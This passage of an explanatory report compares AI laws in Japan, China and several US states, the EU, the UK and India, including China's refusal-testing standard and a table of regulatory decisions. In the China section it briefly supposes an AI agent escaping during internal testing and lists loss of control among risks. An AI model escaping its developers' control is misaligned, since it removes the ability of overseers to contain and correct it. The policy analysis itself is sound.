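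Japan passed a law in May 2025, mainly to promote AI. The government was worried that the country was falling behind, since an official survey had found that only 9.1 percent of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46.3 percent in the United States. The government also saw public anxiety as one obstacle to adoption, so it presented some attention to risk as a way to get more people to use AI. Officials can investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights and advise the companies involved, but the law sets no fines. The government relies on criminal law and other existing statutes for punishment.

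Japan's experience in autumn 2026 supports part of this approach, because its ordinary privacy law produced the clearest figures on the surge in cyberattacks. But it was impossible to tell from those figures how many of the attacks involved AI.

### China

China regulated generative AI earlier than any other major country. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or harms national unity. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

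Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers must keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. It must also refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable questions, so a developer can't pass the test with a model that refuses everything.

China's government justified its AI rules by citing national security and the public interest, but gave no public evidence that chatbots had caused unrest. It didn't need to persuade a court or an opposition party. In a democracy, such rules would be a reason to fear AI regulation, because the harm officials want to prevent includes criticism of themselves. The rules also exempt AI that companies develop or use without offering to the public, so they wouldn't cover an agent that escaped during internal testing. China's official safety framework of September 2025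 discusses weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but is voluntary.

China shows that a government can test chatbots on a large scale before release. Its models trail the best American ones by only months, and people sometimes cite this as proof that such checks needn't ruin an AI industry. The evidence is weak, because nobody knows how close the models would be without the checks.

### Comparing the decisions

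| Decision | Decisive risk | Evidence cited | Strength of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 veto (2024) | None of the four; Newsom objected to the method | Asked for more | No new law |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Biological attacks and cyberattacks, with loss of control | Expert report, company tests | Transparency rule |
| New York, RAISE Act (2025) | The same | Company tests and misuse reports | Transparency rule, with a new state office |
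| Illinois, SB 315 (2026) | The same | Mythos and recent incidents | Transparency rule with yearly audits |
| Virginia, HB 2094 veto (2025) | None; the bill concerned discrimination | Compliance costs, existing laws | No new law |
| Colorado, replacement (2026) | Markets, through unfair decisions | Work group, industry complaints | Notice and consumer rights |
| European Union (2024) | Markets and political rights, then systemic risk | Little in the recitals on frontier models | Bans, binding duties and fines |
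| United Kingdom (2023) | None | Too little understanding to legislate | State testing, existing regulators |
| India (2025) | Politics, through deepfakes | Review of existing laws | Guidelines, then labelling rules |
| Japan (2025) | None; slow adoption mattered more | Surveys of AI use | Promotion law without fines |
| China (2023) | Politics, as the state defines it | None published | Assessment before release |

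How strongly governments have acted on AI has little to do with the strength of the evidence. China and the EU took the strongest steps but published the least evidence about frontier models, while the British government paid for some of the best tests but passed no AI law based on them. This is partly because these governments were protecting different things. Evidence about viruses or hacking would not have changed China's policy on political speech, and the EU would have wanted common rules for its market even if frontier models had never existed.

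Job losses were not the deciding factor in any government's answer. California's experts left the future of work out of their report, and the EU's rules on hiring software are about fair treatment of applicants, not the number of jobs.

Governments also differ in how much they could achieve. California can inspect companies on its own territory, and the EU can threaten to shut a developer out of a market of 450 million people. India and Japan have fewer leading developers to regulate and a lot to gain from using other countries' models. A strict Japanese licensing law might only have delayed new models for Japanese customers without reducing the danger from those models.
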